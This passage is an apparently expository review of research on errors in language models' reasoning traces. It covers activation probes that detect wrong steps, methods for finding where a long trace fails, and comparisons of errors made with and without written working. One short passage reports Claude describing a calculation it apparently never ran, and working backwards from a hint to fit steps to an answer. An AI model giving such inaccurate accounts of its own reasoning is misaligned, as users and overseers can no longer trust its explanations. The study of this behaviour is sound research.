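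For a sum of this kind, a wrong digit usually marks a failed computation. The activations favoured the wrong digit before the model wrote it, so the error did not come from chance in sampling. However, about half of the steps were wrong by design. In ordinary traces most steps are right, so a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false.

The model rarely corrected its errors when they were pointed out. One detector flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong. When the researchers told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and had it redo the calculation, it corrected 11.8 per cent of the wrong steps and left all 22 correct ones unchanged.

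### Errors that the network registers after writing them

In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues studied a different failure on iGSM problems. Each step of a solution starts by naming the quantity to compute, and the most common mistake is to name one whose inputs are not yet available. The network cannot erase the name once it has written it.

Just after the network named a quantity, a probe classified that quantity as ready or not ready with 99 per cent accuracy. But on the network's own first mistakes, the probe correctly classified the quantity as not ready only about 60 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy can still be 99 per cent because mistakes are rare.

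The 60 per cent are errors that become detectable in the network's activations only after it has chosen a quantity. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network has many candidates to evaluate before it writes a quantity, and can then focus its attention on the inputs to that one. They call the resulting activations "regretful", but the finding is only that the activations contain information that came too late to affect the choice.

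The researchers had a program delete each sentence the probe flagged as a mistake and let the network write another, with at most ten retries per solution. Accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose from 78 to 80 per cent. The gain was much larger with a perfect detector.

Accuracy was highest, at about 94 per cent, when a new network was trained on solutions in which half of the steps began with a wrong choice followed by a marker for going back. Small adjustments to a network already trained on error-free solutions worked much less well. Detecting an error and correcting it therefore seem to be separate abilities.

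Activations may also contain information about what the model will do with an error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes probes that used Gemma 2 9B's activations before, at and after an altered step in a correct trace to predict whether the model would bypass the error or carry it forward. On a balanced set of cases, the probes were 13 to 29 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common outcome.

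### Predicting that the answer will be wrong

A probe can also predict a wrong final answer without locating any false step. Ye and colleagues had already reported in Part 2.1 that some errors were predictable before the network began its solution. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models internally detect errors in their reasoning while expressing confidence in it.

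A probe on Qwen2.5-3B predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 95 when read at the end of the trace. It scored 79 when read after the first step, compared with 59 for a classifier that used only the words of that step. The model's self-rated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

This is weak evidence of hidden awareness. After the first step, the trace may not contain an error yet, and the activations also encode the question, so the probe may partly be detecting hard questions. Yuan and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong traces for the same question. For the 3B model, the wrong traces received higher error scores on average, but only 18 questions had both kinds of trace. For the 14B model, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.45.

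They also tried to use the signal to improve the model's answers and concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". When the probe chose the most promising of 12 traces, the 3B model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a majority vote. Mixing activations from a correct trace with those of a new one in equal parts reduced the model's accuracy from 65 per cent to zero.

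Blending activations from two texts failed so badly that it reveals little about causes, because the mixture may be unlike anything the network normally computes. Subtracting the error signal from the 7B model's activations also raised its accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent, which is evidence against their conclusion, though the set of questions was small.

To repair 7 × 14 = 98, the network had to add instead of multiply. Unlike the multiplication feature, a signal that only separates good traces from bad ones does not specify which operation to use, so removing it does not steer the network toward a particular correction.

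### Locating the failure in a long trace

Zhao and colleagues left out models that search and backtrack at length, because those models' traces can obscure the computation behind a single step. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied such traces in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.

They looked for the step after which the model could hardly ever recover, whether or not that step is false. To find it, they restarted the model from many points in a wrong trace and counted how often it reached the right answer. If V_t is the success rate when the model continues from step t, the step they wanted is

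t* = min{t : max_{t′ ≥ t} V_{t′} ≤ 0.1},

the first step from which no later point in the trace has a success rate above 10 per cent. Suppose the model succeeds in 5 of 8 attempts from the question alone, and then in 4, 0, 2, 0 and 0 of 8 after steps 1 to 5. The failed step is step 4. The zero after step 2 does not count, because the model still succeeded twice from step 3.

No single probe located this step better than a rule that always predicted a late step using only the trace's length. With the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to locate the step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Another probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 81, only slightly better than the 77 or 78 of a classifier that used features of the text.

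The definition makes the task especially hard because whether step 4 is the last chance depends on steps the model hasn't written yet, so its activations at step 4 may not contain the answer. Each step was at least 400 tokens long, and the probes read only one position per step, which could easily miss one wrong equation. The result therefore doesn't show that false steps in long traces leave no sign inside the model.

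A probe's output can depend heavily on how it was trained. Subhnil and colleagues compared traces that became unrecoverable partway through with wrong traces that stayed recoverable throughout. One probe usually gave the unrecoverable traces a higher chance of being correct, while another probe on the same activations usually gave them a lower one.

### Masking a step and following the argument

All of these methods examine activations at particular points in a trace. Bogdan and colleagues developed a method called Thought Anchors in 2025 to measure whether a later step depends on an earlier one inside the network. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method records the model's probabilities for the later step's tokens, masks the earlier step so the model cannot attend to it, and computes the probabilities again. For each token in the later step, it takes the logarithm of the KL divergence,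 a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score is the average of these values.

Lee and colleagues compared these scores with the arrows in ReasoningFlow, which mark how the text of one step relates to that of another. On competition mathematics traces from QwQ-32B, the scores predicted the arrows better than chance, but not significantly better than picking the nearest earlier steps. They conclude that causal dependencies inside the model do not reflect the structure of the text.

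If this is right, a reader who follows a wrong value from one step to another may be following a link that the model never used. For example, the model might have recomputed the value from the question. But the mismatch could also come from the masking score or the arrows.

Masking can miss a real dependency. If step 1 gives a value and step 7 repeats it, the model can still copy the value from step 7 when step 1 is masked. Averaging the log divergence over a step's tokens can also obscure a dependency. Suppose a later step has 30 tokens, and masking a distant step makes the divergence 100 times larger at one crucial digit. This raises the score by ln(100)/30 ≈ 0.15. Masking a neighbouring step would raise it by about as much if it made the divergence only 17 per cent larger at every token, perhaps by disturbing the wording.

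The annotation has weaknesses of its own. Language models drew most of the arrows, and they were less accurate than the human annotators, who agreed closely with each other (a score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect). Some arrows also don't mean that one step was used to produce another. One type joins two steps that reach the same conclusion independently, and masking the first might not change the second.

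The comparison is mainly evidence against the masking score, which seems to respond more to distance than to a step's content. It does not settle whether the text reflects the computation. A fairer comparison would use only arrows that represent inferences, choose among earlier steps at the same distance, and score only the tokens that state the result. Researchers could also change a value instead of masking it, as in the experiments with inserted mistakes, and see which later steps change.

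## Do errors in traces match the errors models make without them?

Researchers can also study a false step without looking inside the network, by asking the model the same question without a trace and checking whether it makes the same mistake. What they learn depends on whether they ask about a single step or the whole problem.

### One step and a whole problem

Suppose a model writes "27 + 48 = 65" in the middle of a trace, when the correct sum is 75. The trace has no working for the sum, so the model produced the 65 in one or two forward passes, much as it would if someone had asked only for 27 + 48. If the network uses the same internal routine in both cases, the same features, such as carries and larger numbers, should make errors more common in both. The wrong digits should match too, so when the model gets the isolated sum wrong, it should tend to answer 65 again rather than 74 or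 85.

Finding that a model makes the same errors on single steps with and without a trace would help with diagnosis, because an analyst could study the fault on thousands of isolated sums. But if the model fails on the same whole problems in the same way with or without a trace, the trace probably made little difference, and its first false step may not explain the failure.

| View of the trace | The step asked alone | The whole problem without a trace |
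|---|---|---|
| It records the procedure | The same sums fail, with the same wrong digits | Different failures wherever the problem needs a trace |
| It accompanies an answer the model would have given anyway | No definite prediction | The same failures, with the same wrong answers |
| It helps the model, but not through what its steps mean | No definite prediction | Fewer failures, with no link to which steps are false |

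Kambhampati and colleagues allow for the last possibility, so a difference in accuracy can't settle the matter. Small models trained on iGSM were about four times as accurate on 15-operation problems with a trace as without one. This is evidence against only the second view.

### What errors in single steps can explain

Suppose a problem has three steps, and the model gets each of them wrong 4 per cent of the time when asked separately. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one step goes wrong is

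1 − (1 − 0.04)³ ≈ 0.115,

or 11.5 per cent. Now suppose the model is wrong 40 per cent of the time when it has to answer the whole problem at once. Errors in the three steps cannot account for this. Even if they never occurred together, they would add up to only 12 per cent. Independent errors would produce a 40 per cent failure rate only if each step failed 15.7 per cent of the time.

Dziri and colleagues prove a general version for n independent steps with error rate ε. If c is the greatest chance that wrong intermediate results still combine into the right answer, the overall error rate is at least

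(1 − c)(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ).

When c is 10 per cent, the bound in the example falls from 11.5 to 10.4 per cent. The proof assumes that the model combines the intermediate results perfectly, but a model that answers immediately may not. It has to choose the operations, keep the intermediate results in its activations and finish in very few passes. These demands presumably cause the further errors, which testing the model on isolated sums would not reveal.

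### How models calculate without writing steps

Studies of direct answering suggest that models may not add column by column, so an error like "27 + 48 = 65" may not be a forgotten carry, even though it looks like one.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They judged a component important if replacing its activation with its activation from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", greatly changed the answer's probability. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

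Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even. Each slightly raises the probability of certain answers, and for 226 − 68 their combined effect favours 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and it fell more on problems where that heuristic applied.

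They also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, so the model didn't lack heuristics, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. If this is how the errors arise, there may be no internal step at which the model dropped a carry. The difference in support was small, though, and the researchers defined the types of heuristic themselves. They also acknowledge that Llama 3 handles any number up to 1,000 as a single token, and that a model that processes numbers digit by digit might work differently.

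Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths that Claude uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate were about 92 and the last digit 5, the closest number ending in 5 would be 95, the correct answer.

Other accounts describe a more orderly method than a bag of heuristics. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with a "Clock" algorithm. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, describes a module that solves several small sums in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders of the sum after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4.

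These accounts suggest another explanation for the 65. If the last-digit path gives the correct 5 and the rough estimate is too low, the model could answer 65 without having carried anything. The two explanations predict different errors. A forgotten carry makes the answer to 27 + 48 exactly ten too small but doesn't affect 23 + 46, which has no carry. A poor estimate could give 85 as well as 65 for the first sum, and 59 or 79 instead of 69 for the second.

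### Describing a method afterwards

When asked how it got 95 for 36 + 59, Claude described the standard method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but develop their own strategies for doing the calculations.

Claude's description doesn't match the mechanism the researchers found, but it is not an unfaithful trace, because Claude wrote it after answering 95 and it could not have influenced that answer. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9" before answering, those digits would have been part of the input when it wrote the result. Carrying might then have been its real method, even if it had found 6 + 9 another way.

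Text written before the answer can still be misleading. Anthropic gives three examples:

- To find the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote a trace that included the square root of 64, and the researchers found features for that intermediate step.
- When it had to find the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no sign of one.
- When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

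Anthropic's failure to find one calculation is weaker evidence than the calculation it did find, because its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### The same sum inside and outside a trace

The internal signs of an arithmetic error seem to be similar in traces and in isolated sums, since the detectors that Sun and colleagues trained on isolated sums also worked in Gemma 2 2B's traces. The match was not perfect, because a probe built on the assumption that digits are arranged in a circle decoded the model's next digit about 92 per cent of the time in isolated sums but only about 85 per cent in traces.

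Most of Gemma's errors on isolated three-digit sums were in the first digit. The model writes this digit before the others, so it has to allow for any carry from columns it has not yet written. A pupil avoids this difficulty by working from right to left. A trace that listed the columns in that order would change the task and perhaps the errors.

A shared internal sign does not show that the same sums fail in both settings. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) come closer to testing this in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave nine models versions of 100 grade-school word problems with increasingly large numbers, up to ten million. Arithmetic errors became more common as the numbers grew. When asked separately for sums that had gone wrong inside a word problem, the models did much better.

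This suggests that sums are harder inside a word problem, but retesting only failed sums exaggerates the effect. Suppose every sum independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing in each setting. Then 95 per cent of the sums that failed in a word problem would succeed alone, even though neither setting is harder. Shrestha and colleagues always took the most probable token, so repeating an identical question should give the same answer, but changing the surrounding text can act like a new random draw. A fair test would also retest sums that the models got right.

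Some errors in traces have no counterpart when a model is given a sum on its own. With the largest numbers, Qwen 2.5 7B miscopied a number in 4 of 100 sampled responses. A model might, for example, copy 1,337,042 as 13,337,042 and then correctly add 5 to get 13,337,047. Asking it only for 13,337,042 + 5 would not reproduce the mistake.

Larger numbers also made models reason worse. Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each wrong solution into a program, which corrected any arithmetic and copying mistakes. If the program still gave the wrong answer, they counted a logical error. Between the smallest and largest replacement numbers, logical errors rose by 14 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and about 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but hardly at all for GPT-4o. This weakens one of the predicted signs of a shared routine, since errors could rise with the size of the numbers in both traces and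 isolated sums because large numbers make everything harder.

### Whole problems with and without a trace

In tests by Dziri and colleagues, GPT-4 was more accurate on most problem sizes when the worked examples in its prompt included scratchpads. Its accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew, with or without scratchpads.

The wrong answers also had something in common. Dziri and colleagues predicted which digits of a product a model could get right without doing the whole multiplication. They measured how much a set of input digits X reveals about an output digit Y:

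RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The result is 0 if X reveals nothing and 1 if it determines Y completely.

The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, so the value is 1. The first digits of the two numbers give a value of about 0.79 for the product's first digit. They reveal far less about its second digit, with a value of about 0.09 for three-digit numbers. In 37 × 48, for example, 7 × 8 = 56 fixes the last digit as 6, and the product must lie between 1,200 and 2,000, so it starts with 1. A model could get both digits right and still answer 1,676 instead of 1,776.

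The models learned these patterns both with and without scratchpads. But a mistake in a middle column of long multiplication can also leave the first and last digits correct, so the shared pattern does not show that the models used the same method in both cases. The versions of GPT-3 that Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned are even harder to compare, because one was trained on scratchpads and another on answers alone, and their training problems covered different ranges.

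Writing steps can also lower accuracy. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) compared two prompts for ChatGPT on a set of calculations. ChatGPT got 74 per cent right when told to "Calculate:" and 66 per cent when told to solve the equation step by step. On logarithms, accuracy fell from 56 to 28 per cent. However, ChatGPT answered easy questions directly but wrote out steps for long expressions under either prompt.

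Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*. They gave seven models 980 exam questions from MMLU. For direct answers, they supplied the opening words of the final answer, so the model had to answer immediately. For traces, they allowed up to 10,000 tokens.

They did not report how often both methods failed on the same question, but their figures imply a minimum. They also tested a third method, in which the model answers directly but skips or repeats some of its layers, and reported the share of questions that at least one of the three methods got right. For Gemma 4 31B this was 94.3 per cent. All three failed on the other 5.7 per cent, so direct answers and traces both failed on at least that share. The table compares this minimum with the overlap expected if the two kinds of failure were independent.

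| Model | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.2% | 29.4% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 62.9% | 18.7% | 22.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 61.8% | 55.4% | 17.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.7% | 72.4% | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.5% | 82.3% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84.2% | 89.5% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
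| Gemma 4 31B | 88.2% | 92.9% | 0.8% | 5.7% |

For six of the seven models, failures with and without a trace overlap more than they would if they were independent. Gemma 4 31B failed on 7.1 per cent of questions when it wrote a trace, and it also failed on at least four-fifths of those questions when it didn't.

The traces may still have made a difference. Some questions are hard with or without a trace, perhaps because the model lacks a fact that reasoning can't supply. A wrong answer key would also make both methods fail, as would the strict scoring, which required the model to reproduce the text of the correct option. The figures don't show whether the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

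Some failures occurred only with a trace. Ministral was 6.4 points less accurate with a trace than without one, so it got at least 6.4 per cent of questions right without a trace and wrong with one. Some of those traces may have reached the token limit before the model finished, and a failure of that kind may have no first false step. On visual puzzles written out as text, the DeepSeek model never finished its trace at any limit tested. It did best with a limit of 256 tokens, and longer limits made it worse.

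### Does a trace do the same work as extra layers?

Štefánik and colleagues used the third method to compare what happens inside the model with and without a trace. Running a short block of layers a second time sometimes turns a wrong direct answer into a right one. A trace also gives the model more computation, so perhaps a successful trace makes the same correction. If so, a trace and a direct answer could both fail because that correction is missing.

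To test this, they recorded how a repeated block changed the model's internal state and looked for the same change while the model wrote traces for the same problem. They used pairs of traces that shared a question and were identical up to a certain token, after which one led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. They compared the states at the token where the traces split.

The change appeared in the traces at the same depth in the network as the repeated block, but it was no stronger in traces that succeeded than in those that failed. On the exam questions, the difference in similarity was 0.003, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.008 to 0.014. The change was also similar whether repetition made a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct.

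The similarity therefore seems to reflect something the layers do routinely, rather than a correction shared by both routes. The test covered only two models, with 32 exam questions for one and 74 word problems for the other. It examined only the token where the traces diverged, so it could have missed a later correction, and it did not compare the wrong answers themselves.

### Comparing errors item by item

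A brief search found no study that gives one model the same items with and without a trace and checks whether its wrong answers match. The experiment would be fairly simple to run.

For single steps, researchers could collect sums from a model's traces, including those it got right, and record each with the numbers the model used. They would have the model complete each sum many times, both alone and from the original trace cut off at the equals sign. Supplying the start of the answer, as Štefánik and colleagues did, would stop the model from writing extra working. A third version, with the sum placed in unrelated text as long as the trace, would show whether any extra errors came from the trace itself or just from the longer input.

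If the two settings share a routine, the sums that fail most often in traces should also fail most often alone, even among sums with equally large numbers and equally many carries. To compare the wrong answers, let P(w) be the share of the errors in traces that give the answer w, and Q(w) the share of the errors on the isolated sum that do. The chance that a wrong answer from each setting agrees is

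M = Σ P(w) Q(w),

where the sum runs over all wrong answers. Suppose the model's errors on 27 + 48 are 65 in 80 per cent of cases and 85 in 20 per cent within traces, and 65 in 60 per cent and 74 in 40 per cent when it gets the sum alone. M is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Two errors from traces would agree 68 per cent of the time, and two errors on the isolated sum 52 per cent, so the settings agree with each other almost as well as the isolated errors agree among themselves. Researchers would also need to check how often errors on different sums miss by the same amount, since a model that is often wrong by ten would produce many matches anyway.

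Researchers would count the whole problems that the model fails only with a trace, only without one, and both ways, then compare its two answers to each problem it fails both ways. In the problem about Julia's spoons, a model might write "12 − 5 − 3 = 4" in its trace. If it answers 20 without a trace, it has probably added all three numbers, which is a different mistake. If it answers 4 again, it may have misread the problem before writing anything. Researchers could then correct the written step to "12 + 3 − 5 = 10" and ask for the final answer. If the model still answered 4, the false step would not have caused the error.
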